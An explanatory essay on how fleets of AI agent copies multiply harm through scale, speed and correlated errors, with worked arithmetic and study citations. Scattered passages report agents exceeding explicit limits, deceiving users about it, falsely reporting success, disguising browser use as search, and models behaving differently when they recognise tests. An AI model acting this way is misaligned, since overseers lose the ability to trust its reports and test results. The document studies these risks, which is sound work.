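# How scale, speed and correlated action multiply the harm AI agents do, and how to contain it

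## Why many fast copies of one agent need their own risk assessment

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to take actions as well as write text. It can send messages, buy goods, edit records or delete files. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in its introduction to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), defines an agent as software that uses such a model "to plan and execute self-directed actions to achieve human-specified goals". Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote the report for the department at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. They explain that an agent works in a loop. The model plans the next step, the surrounding software carries it out through a tool, and the result goes back into the model as input. The loop repeats until the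 task is done.

Because an agent is software, an operator can run ten thousand copies of it. Each running copy is called an instance. Copies of the same agent share a model and instructions, but each has its own conversation and its own record of what has happened so far. A fleet is all the copies that one operator runs or, in a wider sense, all the copies anywhere that share one model. Large fleets make economic sense because, as the survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes, a developer can spread the vast cost of training a model over millions of instances.

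Most safety testing checks whether one agent behaves well. It leaves out three things that multiply the harm from that agent's mistakes. Scale leads to more actions and so more errors, speed allows more errors before anyone can respond, and correlation makes errors happen at the same time.

### An example fleet

Suppose a retailer runs 10,000 copies of a customer-service agent. Each copy can issue refunds and edit customers' accounts, and each takes 100 actions a day, so the fleet takes 1,000,000 actions a day. The fleet size is invented, but Reid and colleagues list customer-service agents with refund authority and access to account history among the systems that companies already run.

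Now suppose that one action in 100,000 is a serious error, such as a refund to the wrong person or the closure of the wrong account. (This per-action error rate is an assumption. Measured rates vary a great deal with the task, and estimating them is a job of its own.) A single copy would make a serious error about once in 1,000 days, or nearly three years. Most companies would be delighted with an employee like that. The fleet makes 10 a day:

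10,000 copies × 100 actions × 1/100,000 = 10 errors a day

The agent is the same in both calculations. Scale also changes which situations count as rare. On average, a single copy would take 27 years to encounter an odd request that turns up once in a million actions, while the fleet would encounter one every day.

Speed doesn't change the error rate per action, but it does change how many errors happen before someone steps in. The example fleet takes about 700 actions a minute if they are spread evenly over the day, with each copy acting about once every 14 minutes. If each copy acted every ten seconds instead, the fleet would finish its million actions in under 17 minutes. The expected number of errors would still be 10, but they could all happen while a manager was in a meeting.

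The damage a fleet does depends on the response time, which is the time from the first harmful action until the fleet has stopped, including the time people need to notice the problem, decide what to do and carry out the halt. A rough estimate of the damage is the number of actions per minute, times the share that go wrong, times the response time in minutes. On an ordinary day the example fleet makes 0.4 serious errors an hour, so a faster halt would prevent almost no harm. But if a faulty update to the refund tool makes one action in ten go wrong, the fleet makes about 70 errors a minute. With a response time of one hour, that adds up to more than 4,000 errors. Cutting the response time to ten minutes reduces the total to about 700.

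So speed is mostly dangerous when errors are correlated. When errors are scattered thinly through the day, each one is finished before anyone could have prevented it, and the next is hours away, so a fast response does little good. A fast response helps when errors cluster, which depends on how correlated they are.

### The same average, a different worst day

Errors are independent when knowing that one copy made a mistake doesn't help predict whether others will. They are correlated when they occur together more often than they would by chance. This usually happens because of a common cause, a shared factor that makes many copies fail at once: the model, the instructions, a tool, an update, or an input that many copies receive.

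The multiplication above gives an expected 10 errors a day whether or not the errors are independent, so two fleets with the same average can behave very differently. In one fleet, every error is independent. In the other, the copies make no serious errors on ordinary days, but on average once in 1,000 days a common cause leads every copy to make one. That is 10,000 errors in one day, or an average of 10 a day over 1,000 days.

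| | Independent errors | Rare simultaneous failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors a day | 10 | 10 |
| Ordinary day | 4 to 16 | 0 |
| Worst day in about 1,000 | about 21 | 10,000 |
| Staff time to repair the worst day, at 15 minutes an error | about 5 hours | 2,500 hours |
| Chance that a 30-day trial of the whole fleet shows no serious error | practically nil | 97% |

If errors are independent, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern of many unlikely events that do not influence one another, and stays close to its average. A day with 30 or more errors would occur about once in 11,000 years. The retailer can hire one person to correct mistakes and be fairly sure that one person will always be enough. When the copies all fail at once, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to correct a single day's mistakes, and some of those mistakes (a deleted account,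 a refund that a fraudster has already spent) may be impossible to repair by the time anyone gets to them. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but simultaneous failure does more harm because repair capacity is limited and harm rises steeply once errors exceed it.

The last row of the table is probably the biggest problem for anyone who has to approve such a fleet. A month's trial would reveal about 300 errors in the fleet with independent errors and very likely none in the fleet with correlated errors. A manager who compared the two results would choose the fleet that can have a catastrophic day.

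Real fleets will fall between these extremes, with a steady trickle of separate mistakes and an occasional common failure. An operator has to measure how much each contributes to the total. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) takes the term "systemic" from finance, where it describes an event with very large consequences, even if the event is unlikely. The 10,000-error day fits that description, but it does not show up in a daily average.

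### Harm without any error

Copies can also do damage together when none of them has made a mistake. Reid and colleagues use the term "destabilising dynamics" for cases where many agents operate independently but act in unison, and so disrupt the environment they share. Their example is a market such as insurance or household energy, with a few sellers and many customers who each have an agent shop for them. When one seller cuts its price slightly, the agents all respond to the same signal and a mass of customers switches at once. The swamped seller raises its price, so the agents move everyone to the next cheapest seller, which raises its price in turn. Each switch is a sensible purchase, but together they form a feedback loop, in which the effects of an action prompt more actions of the same kind.

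Reid and colleagues compare the pattern to bank runs and the 2010 stock-market "flash crash". Runs and crashes are old, but Reid and colleagues think the new risk is that agents could bring fast algorithmic feedback loops, so far mostly limited to high-frequency trading, to ordinary markets. They suggest compulsory delays between a decision and the resulting transaction, and market-wide monitoring that triggers a pause. Whoever runs the shared market has to do both, since no single customer's agent can see the whole pattern.

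For now, this part of the case rests on analogy. Hammond and colleagues, who study related problems, acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had mainly studied such dynamics in small, abstract games with simple AI systems. Still, a modest version could happen at the retailer. If a delivery failure affected 50,000 customers, the copies could offer each of them the refund that the instructions permit. An auditor would approve any one of those refunds, but the total may be far more than the retailer would have agreed to pay.

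### Who is worried, and who need not be

Hammond and colleagues argue that a great many agents are likely to run on a handful of similar models, because few organisations can afford to train a leading model. Seemingly unrelated agents at different companies would then share weaknesses, biases and security holes. Overlap in training data could make them even more alike. If that is right, the retailer's 10,000 copies are only some of the agents that could fail together, and the retailer cannot observe the others.

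Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) at the Gradient Institute examine the risks within a single organisation in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They write, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". One failure they describe is "monoculture collapse", in which agents on the same or similar models all fail on the same input. In their hypothetical example, a bank uses five variants of one model to catch fraud, and a criminal finds a phrase that the model misreads. All five agents pass the transaction, and the bank takes their agreement as a sign of high confidence, so the redundancy that was supposed to catch mistakes hides this one.

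The institute's 2026 report shifts its emphasis to speed and the number of agents. A failure can spread through a system faster than a person can intervene, and one flaw in an agent's specification can recur in every instance, a problem with "no analogue in a workforce of independently minded employees". According to Reid and colleagues (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues backed by more than thirty countries, similarly finds that agent failures pose distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to intervene. It also finds that interactions between agents add further risks.

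The contrast with human employees is a little overdrawn, because ten thousand clerks who follow the same faulty memo will also make the same mistake. The difference is one of degree, but it may still be large, since some clerks would question the memo, a few would ignore it, and head office would probably hear about the problem within hours.

A more sceptical view is that these are ordinary reliability problems with known remedies. Companies have run thousands of identical copies of ordinary software for decades, and one bad line of code can break all of them at once. Engineers guard against this by releasing changes to a few machines first, limiting how fast any program can act, cutting it off automatically when some measurement goes out of bounds, and keeping a switch that stops everything. The arithmetic of the example fleet would be the same for 10,000 ticket machines. Even Reid and colleagues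 partly agree. They write that some of the failures in their 2026 report call only for extending what organisations already do with fallible people: minimal permissions, separate roles for starting and approving a consequential action, audit trails, and checks on suppliers.

Sceptics can also point out that an experienced software engineer would recognise nearly all the measures that Hammond and colleagues recommend against correlated failures. They propose deploying updates gradually, monitoring for correlated behaviour, and using a mixture of different models. They also mention automatic circuit breakers like those stock exchanges use.

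The disagreement seems to depend on whether agents are enough like ordinary software for the remedies to keep working. Reid and colleagues (2025) list several traits of language models that bear on this. Small changes in the wording of a request can change what an agent does, and an agent can be expert at one task but fail at a simpler, related one. Both traits make it hard to find in advance the inputs that would make every copy fail. This weakens the sceptic's case, because ordinary reliability work relies heavily on testing before release. But models also generate output partly by random sampling, so two copies may respond differently to the same request. Errors caused by this randomness will tend to scatter, which is the manageable case in the table, while errors caused by a weakness in the shared model will tend to coincide.

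The following sections test both views. Much of the answer depends on how often a fleet's copies err and how much of that error they share.

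## Estimating how many errors a fleet will make

The example fleet's rate of one serious error in 100,000 actions was an assumption. To estimate how many errors a real fleet will make, an operator has to decide what counts as an error, find out how often one happens and multiply that rate by the number of actions the fleet takes. The first two steps are hard, partly because serious errors may be too rare to show up in any test of practical size.

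### From a definition to a daily total

A good definition of a harmful error leads two people reading the same log to identify the same errors. For example, "the agent refunded an order that belonged to someone else" is a better definition than "the agent handled the customer badly", which two people could easily apply differently.

The number of errors depends heavily on what counts as one. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents, which write and run programs. Using a language model, they found 16,118 episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. In nine out of ten, the developer lost only time and trust. In 1,372, the agent damaged code, a project or an outside system, and in 11 of those the damage was hard to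 reverse.

The next choice is the unit. An operator can count errors per action, per session or per task, and can convert between units with a short formula. If each action goes wrong with probability p, the chance that k actions all go right is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At one error in 100,000 actions, a copy that takes 100 actions a day has a 0.1% chance of an error on any given day. Multiplying the error rate by the number of actions gives nearly the same answer as the formula when the risk is small, but overstates larger risks. With an error rate of 1% and 100 actions, multiplication gives 100% and the formula gives 63%.

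Multiplication gives the average number of errors, and the formula gives the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as equal in its example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The average is one harmful answer a day, but more than a third of days would pass without any. Staffing and repair budgets depend on the average, while the chance of at least one error matters when a single error would be a disaster.

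Reversing the formula converts a rate per session into a rate per action. The 11 hard-to-reverse episodes come to one in about 1,900 sessions. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier count of more than 355,000 tool calls (single actions) in 6,000 sessions, or about 59 a session. If all the sessions in their own data were that long, the rate would be about 1 in 110,000 actions. The table repeats this calculation for each definition, using simple division where a session can contain several episodes, and applies the result to a fleet the size of the retailer's.

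| What counts as an error | Episodes in 20,574 sessions | Rough rate per action | Errors a day in 1,000,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breakdown the developer objected to | 16,118 | 1 in 75 | 13,000 |
| Damage to code, projects or outside systems | 1,372 | 1 in 900 | 1,100 |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 11 | 1 in 110,000 | 9 |

These rates come from coding, so the retailer shouldn't use them for customer service. But the estimates differ by a factor of more than 1,000 even though they come from the same logs, so an error rate means little without a definition of what counts as an error.

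The conversion assumes that errors are independent and that every session carries the same risk, but neither is quite true. Tang and colleagues found an average of 0.78 breakdowns a session. If these were spread at random, about 54% of sessions would have at least one. They also report how often a session with a breakdown follows another, and from those figures the real share works out to closer to 41%, because errors cluster in some sessions. An operator who knew only the 41% and used the formula to calculate a rate per action would underestimate the number of errors by about a third.

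The last step is to weight errors by how much they cost. Suppose the retailer's million daily actions consist of 900,000 edits to customer records, 90,000 refunds and 10,000 account closures, each with an error rate of 1 in 100,000. On average, the fleet will make nine wrong edits and about one wrong refund a day, and one wrong closure every ten days. If these cost $2, $60 and $2,000 to fix, the average daily costs are $18, $54 and $200. Closures account for 1% of the errors but nearly three-quarters of the cost. That is a good reason to require a person to approve closures, if people can keep up with 10,000 requests a day.

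Errors that nobody can undo need a separate line because they have no repair cost. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, sampled 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers' agents and judged 0.8% to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. If that share applied to the retailer and errors were spread evenly across its agents' actions, the fleet would make an irreversible mistake about once every 12 days. Both assumptions are doubtful. A customer-service agent sends messages all day, so its share of irreversible actions is likely to be much higher. Errors also seem to be spread unevenly. Most of Tang and colleagues' 11 worst cases involved an agent that overstepped an explicit limit on what it could do, for example by publishing a release without confirmation. It is safer to list the irreversible actions and estimate their error rate separately.

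### What clean tests can establish

Suppose the retailer tests its agent 10,000 times and finds no errors. The agent could still do a lot of harm. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np reaches about 3. So after n clean tests the retailer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

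After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the error rate is 3 in 10,000. At a million actions a day, that allows up to 300 errors a day, 30 times what the retailer had assumed. The retailer would need 300,000 clean tests to bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000. If one of those tests failed, the limit would rise to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, and the retailer would need around 470,000 tests to get it back down to 1 in 100,000.

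An agent also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate were 1 in 100,000, it would get through 300,000 tests without an error only 5% of the time. At 1 in 1,000,000, it would pass about 74% of the time.

A fleet can take 300,000 actions in about seven hours, so volume may not be the main obstacle. Someone or something has to check every result, and a checker that misses half the errors doubles the limit to 6/n. The tests must also resemble the real work. Suppose all the retailer's risk lies in 1,000 unusual requests a day, each with a 1% chance of a serious error. The fleet would make about 10 errors a day, but a test set without any such requests would show none, however large it was. Running the same 300 scenarios 1,000 times each doesn't help much either, because as a sample of what customers ask, it is closer to 300 tests than to 300,000.

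Small differences in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to make an error. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without changing its meaning, and estimated how likely several small open models were to comply. For one request, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and about a one-in-five chance with one of the rewrites. A tester who tried only the original would have recorded the request as safe. Ordinary customer requests may be less sensitive to wording, but the retailer can't assume so without checking.

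Another problem, which more tests cannot fix, is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from ordinary test suites as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model does behave differently in tests, the rule of three gives a limit on its error rate in tests rather than in real use.

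### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Few operators can run hundreds of thousands of carefully checked tests, so researchers have looked for ways to forecast rare failures from small samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a request that received a safe answer may still have, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful one. The researchers call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it for every request in a test set and keep the ten highest values. They then fit a line relating those values to the number of requests, and extend it to the number expected in real use.

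The line relies on a pattern in which each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the negative natural logarithm of the highest probability by a constant ratio. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 163,000 chance of a harmful answer, a negative logarithm of 12, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 8,100 chance, or 9. The ratio is three-quarters, so the forecast is 6.75 for 10,000 requests, a chance of about 1 in 850, and about 5.06 for 100,000, a chance of about 1 in 160. Nobody has seen a request that risky, but a fleet that handles 100,000 requests should expect to receive one.

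Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on attempts to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the models and sample sizes they tried, 72% were. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

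Those results concern the single worst request. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in a whole batch, using the formula above with a different p for each request. Forecasts made from 1,000 test requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average. For the retailer, even a tenfold miss would mean that a forecast of 10 errors a day could stand for anything from 1 to 100. That range is wide, but it is more informative than 10,000 clean tests, which rule out only rates above 300 a day. The method assumes that future requests resemble the test requests, and Jones and colleagues checked it only up to deployments about 1,000 times the size of the test.

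Angell and colleagues have a method for estimating the individual probabilities from fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers much more often, sample from this altered version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If half the altered model's answers are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely from the original, the original's rate is 1 in 10,000. With this technique, known as importance sampling, they estimated rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that define it), so a retailer that rents a closed model from a large developer can't use it. Angell and colleagues also tested only single answers to single queries, not agents that take dozens of actions in a row.

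*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that estimates the chance of a rare event from a series of more common ones. It needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. Suppose 10% of prompts lead to a reply of more than 1,000 words, 10% of those lead to more than 3,000, and 10% of those to more than 10,000. The chance of the longest reply is then 1 in 1,000, but each step only has to estimate a 1 in 10 chance. As few as 200 trials were enough to estimate how often models produce runaway replies that waste computing power. But the prompts are artificial, and Eshra and colleagues describe the results as "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how often the behaviour would occur in use. The retailer could use them to choose between two models, but not to predict its daily errors.

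Other researchers want to find examples of rare failures as well as count them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) benchmarks algorithms that search for likely transcripts in which a model shows a chosen unwanted behaviour. An operator who knows what a failure would look like can define it and set up an alarm for it.

The most practical approach for an operator is probably to replay real work. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took users' conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. Their work covered about 1.3 million conversations. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

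The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was far larger. The researchers forecast that the model would use a web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the live system. Overall, their forecasts were no better than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Replay was more accurate than that assumption mainly when a rate had changed by at least half, which is when an operator most needs a forecast.

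An agent's tools make replay harder, because an untested agent could issue real refunds. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses in 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulating model the original records, a copy of the code and read-only access to outside services. When a separate model tried to tell real task records from simulated ones, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. The retailer could do something similar with its own customer records.

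Even so, OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fleet that takes a million actions a day would make an error just below that threshold almost five times a day. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

### Rates from agents at work

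Data from live use avoid some of these problems because nobody has to guess what users will ask for. Several organisations have published figures, but each counts something different.

| Source | Event | Counted out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Apparently irreversible action, right or wrong | 998,481 tool calls | 0.8% |
| Tang and colleagues, code editors | Breakdown the developer objected to | Messages from the developer | 0.132 each |
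| Tang and colleagues, command line | Breakdown the developer objected to | Messages from the developer | 0.051 each |
| Williams and colleagues | Browser used as a calculator, presented as a search | GPT-5.4 replies | 35.2 per 100,000 |
| *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | Agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions | Nothing | 44 incidents |

Anthropic's figure measures how many actions would be hard to undo if they were wrong, not how many were wrong. The company also found that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude judged each call without seeing the whole session, so a damaging series of harmless-looking steps would not stand out. Some of the actions were probably simulations, and nearly half came from software engineering.

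Tang and colleagues could count a breakdown only if the developer complained in the chat, so they missed mistakes that developers quietly fixed or never noticed. This may partly explain why command-line agents had fewer breakdowns per message than agents in code editors. Developers follow the agent closely in an editor but tend to hand over larger jobs on the command line, and someone who looks only at the finished job will object to fewer of the steps. When command-line agents did damage, it reached outside systems more often (7.8% of cases against 1.6%). The count of 11 hard-to-reverse episodes is also uncertain, because the language model that sorted the episodes got the severity of the damage right 64% of the time when checked against human experts.

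*Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a list of 44 incidents compiled by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR chose 18 from its own tests because they were interesting and took 24 from public documents, mostly reports by the developers. Companies shared the other two anonymously. Nobody knows how many sessions the incidents came from, so the list can't be used to calculate an error rate, and METR says that worse incidents may have gone unreported. The list is useful for deciding which failures to count. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both exceeded its instructions and deceived someone about it, which a retailer might not have thought to include in its definition of an error.

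Ranking these figures, or averaging them into a typical error rate for agents, would therefore be a mistake. They also go out of date. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per message fell significantly between February 2025 and April 2026, although the remaining ones increasingly involved broken rules and false reports of success. An operator needs to calculate its own rate from recent logs, using its own definition of an error. The published figures are more useful for checking whether that rate is plausible.

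### The comparison with people

People make mistakes too, and it is reasonable to say that only the difference between the agent and the person it replaces should count. Human error rates exist for some closely observed jobs. In 2003 Elizabeth Flynn, Kenneth Barker and Bruce Carnahan published a study of 50 American pharmacies, in which pharmacists inspected 4,481 prescriptions that staff had filled. They found 77 departures from what the prescriber had ordered, or 1 in 58, and judged five of them clinically important, or about 1 in 900. (The definition matters as much for people as for agents.)

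If the retailer's clerks made serious errors at that second rate, they would make about 1,100 in a million actions. A fleet that made 10 would be much better, and the retailer would harm its customers by rejecting it for making any errors at all.

But the clerks may never have taken a million actions a day. Agents are cheap to run, so companies are likely to use them for work that nobody did before. If the clerks took 10,000 actions a day, they made about 11 serious errors daily. An agent with one-hundredth of their error rate that takes 100 times as many actions will make about as many errors as they did. Customers may get much more service in return, which could be worth it, but the retailer should compare total errors and total benefits as well as rates.

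Published error rates for agents also reflect a lot of human help. Tang and colleagues found that, among the breakdowns whose ending they could see, the developer had to push back in 91% and the agent corrected itself in only 3%. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. An unsupervised fleet could do more harm than the published rates suggest, even if its agents make the same mistakes.

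Tang and colleagues traced 15% of breakdowns to people giving unclear or incomplete instructions. A human clerk given the same instructions might have asked what they meant, or might also have guessed wrong. The only way to find out is to give agents and clerks the same requests and have graders apply the same definition of an error without knowing who did the work. None of the studies of deployed agents above did this.

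Such a trial would settle which of the two makes fewer errors on average, but not whether the agent's errors arrive together.

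## Testing whether the copies fail together

To find out whether copies err together, an operator needs to measure the correlation between two copies' errors. The correlation is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the copies always err together. In a large fleet, even a tiny correlation can matter a great deal.

### What a small correlation does to the total

Suppose N copies face the same decision, each errs with probability p, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ (the Greek letter rho). The average number of errors is Np, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how far the total tends to stray from that average, is:

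N × p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the variance if the copies fail independently. The bracket accounts for each copy's correlation with the N − 1 others, so its effect grows with the number of copies.

Say the retailer changes its returns policy, and all 10,000 copies have to decide whether the same kind of old order still qualifies for a refund. Each has a 0.1% chance of getting it wrong, so on average 10 get it wrong. The table gives the standard deviation of the number of errors, which is the square root of the variance.

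| Correlation between copies | Average errors | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The last column is N divided by the bracket, a measure that *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) applies to AI investment advisers. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 a fleet of a million copies would be equivalent to only ten independent ones. A small pilot would barely reveal the problem, because with ten copies a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation by only 38%.

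A count of errors can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 100 around an average of 10 means that most decisions cause few errors and a few cause a great many. The formula doesn't determine how many errors the worst decisions cause. In one pattern that fits these numbers, the copies err independently on nine decisions in ten and all succeed or fail together on the rest, so about one decision in 10,000 produces 10,000 errors. In another, the error rate varies more smoothly between decisions, so 94% of decisions cause no errors and the rest cause about 160 on average. One person could repair 160 errors in a week, but not 10,000, so an operator needs to look at the worst cases as well as the correlation.

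### Finding the common cause

The basic test is to run many copies on the same cases, with simulated tools. Suppose the retailer runs 20 copies on each of 1,000 recorded cases and finds 200 errors in the 20,000 runs, a rate of 1%. If the errors were independent, two copies working on the same case would both err about once in 10,000 pairs. But suppose all the errors occur in just 20 cases, with ten of the 20 copies failing on each. Two copies then both err in about 47 pairs out of 10,000. The correlation is:

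(share of pairs in which both err − p²) / p(1 − p) = (0.0047 − 0.0001) / 0.0099 ≈ 0.47

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) uses an equivalent formula for AI systems that check one another's work, and suggests estimating the correlation from past logs, settled cases and deliberate attacks. When checkers share a model family and there is no better evidence, it recommends assuming a high correlation, possibly 1. That is also a sensible default for copies of a single agent.

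The 0.47 figure applies only to copies that meet the same case. The retailer's copies mostly serve different customers, so errors on 20 unusual kinds of request would usually be spread through the day. They would coincide if thousands of people sent the same request, perhaps after a product recall or because a fraudster had posted a phrase that tricks the copies. The retailer also needs to know which of its failing cases could reach many copies at once.

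The next step is to change one shared factor at a time.

| Shared factor | What to change while the rest stays fixed | Sign of a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Run the same cases on a different model | The failures move to different cases |
| Instructions | Reword or reorder them | Many copies stop failing, or start |
| Input | Reword the customer's request without changing its meaning | One wording defeats most copies |
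| Tool | Make it respond slowly, or report failure after it has succeeded | Most copies issue the refund again |
| Data source | Plant a wrong price or delivery record | Most copies act on it without checking elsewhere |

An update can change several of these factors for every copy at once, so releasing one needs its own precautions. Changing one factor at a time can miss failures that occur only when two causes combine, such as a slow tool and an instruction to retry. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) recommends comparing agents' whole configurations, including their memory, surrounding software and past interactions.

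*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often pairs of programs written by AI models failed the same tests. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five programming languages with three styles of prompt, five times for each combination. If one program fails six of 30 tests and another fails five, chance alone would give one shared failure on average (6 × 5 / 30). On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would give. On extreme inputs, such as the largest number a problem allows, 72% did. The choice of model made the most difference, the programming language made some, and the style of prompt made almost none.

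The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most contained the same underlying mistake. An operator who sorted failures by their symptoms would overestimate how varied the copies were. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately by human programmers also often failed on the same inputs.

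### How alike copies and models are

Copies of one model can make very similar choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time to build a computer game. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work on the code, and 18 of them named theirs "mvp-game-loop". The chance that any two of the 30 agents, picked at random, had chosen the same name was at least 35%.

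Agents in a writing workshop who were given no guidance on subject repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program and ran into similar failures, although they could have talked to one another and divided up the work. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players do better by cooperating but are tempted to betray each other, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

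These examples suggest that when one copy makes a bad choice, many others will make it too, although a branch name isn't a mistake and the examples don't give an error correlation. Anthropic's explanation is that only the model, the surrounding software and the context distinguish one agent from another. It expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and don't all run on Claude. The retailer's copies would differ only in their histories. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared language models with people and found that, when nobody had a reason to agree or disagree, the models' choices were much more alike.

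"Algorithmic monoculture" usually refers to many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Models from different companies are often wrong together too, so an operator can't count on avoiding the problem by buying from several of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. It counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that two good models wouldn't seem alike just because both were right. On the smaller leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%.

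Comparing models' shared errors with random picking overstates how much the models fail together, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract independent guessers too. Tieman and Markou corrected for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. They used the other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were, and counted only agreement beyond that level. Most of the pairs of models they compared still agreed more than chance would explain.

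Kim and colleagues also tested what makes two models err alike. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to the rate of agreement. Agreement rose by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger leaderboard, which consists of open models, a shared developer added 7 points, a shared architecture added 8, and the same gain in accuracy added 5. Knowing who developed two models therefore helps predict whether they will err alike, but not reliably. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them, so using both as a safeguard would have added almost no protection.

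Forecasting shows similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula above, three forecasters with an average correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro puts it at 1.3).

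These correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they worked independently. The three models are also old. The study is reasonable evidence that models from different companies tend to miss the same questions, but its figures shouldn't go into a calculation about a fleet's refunds.

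### When agreement helps and when it does damage

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied what such correlation could do to a financial market. They divide each trading agent's action into two parts. One part pushes the price towards what the asset is really worth. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, for instance, the agent buys. The remainder covers everything else that influences the agent, such as recent trends or the tone of the news. Independent remainders would largely cancel out across a big market. If they are correlated, the variance of their average is:

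(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one agent's remainder. The formula has the same structure as the earlier one but describes an average instead of a total. Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged, and Ross and colleagues call this second term a risk floor.

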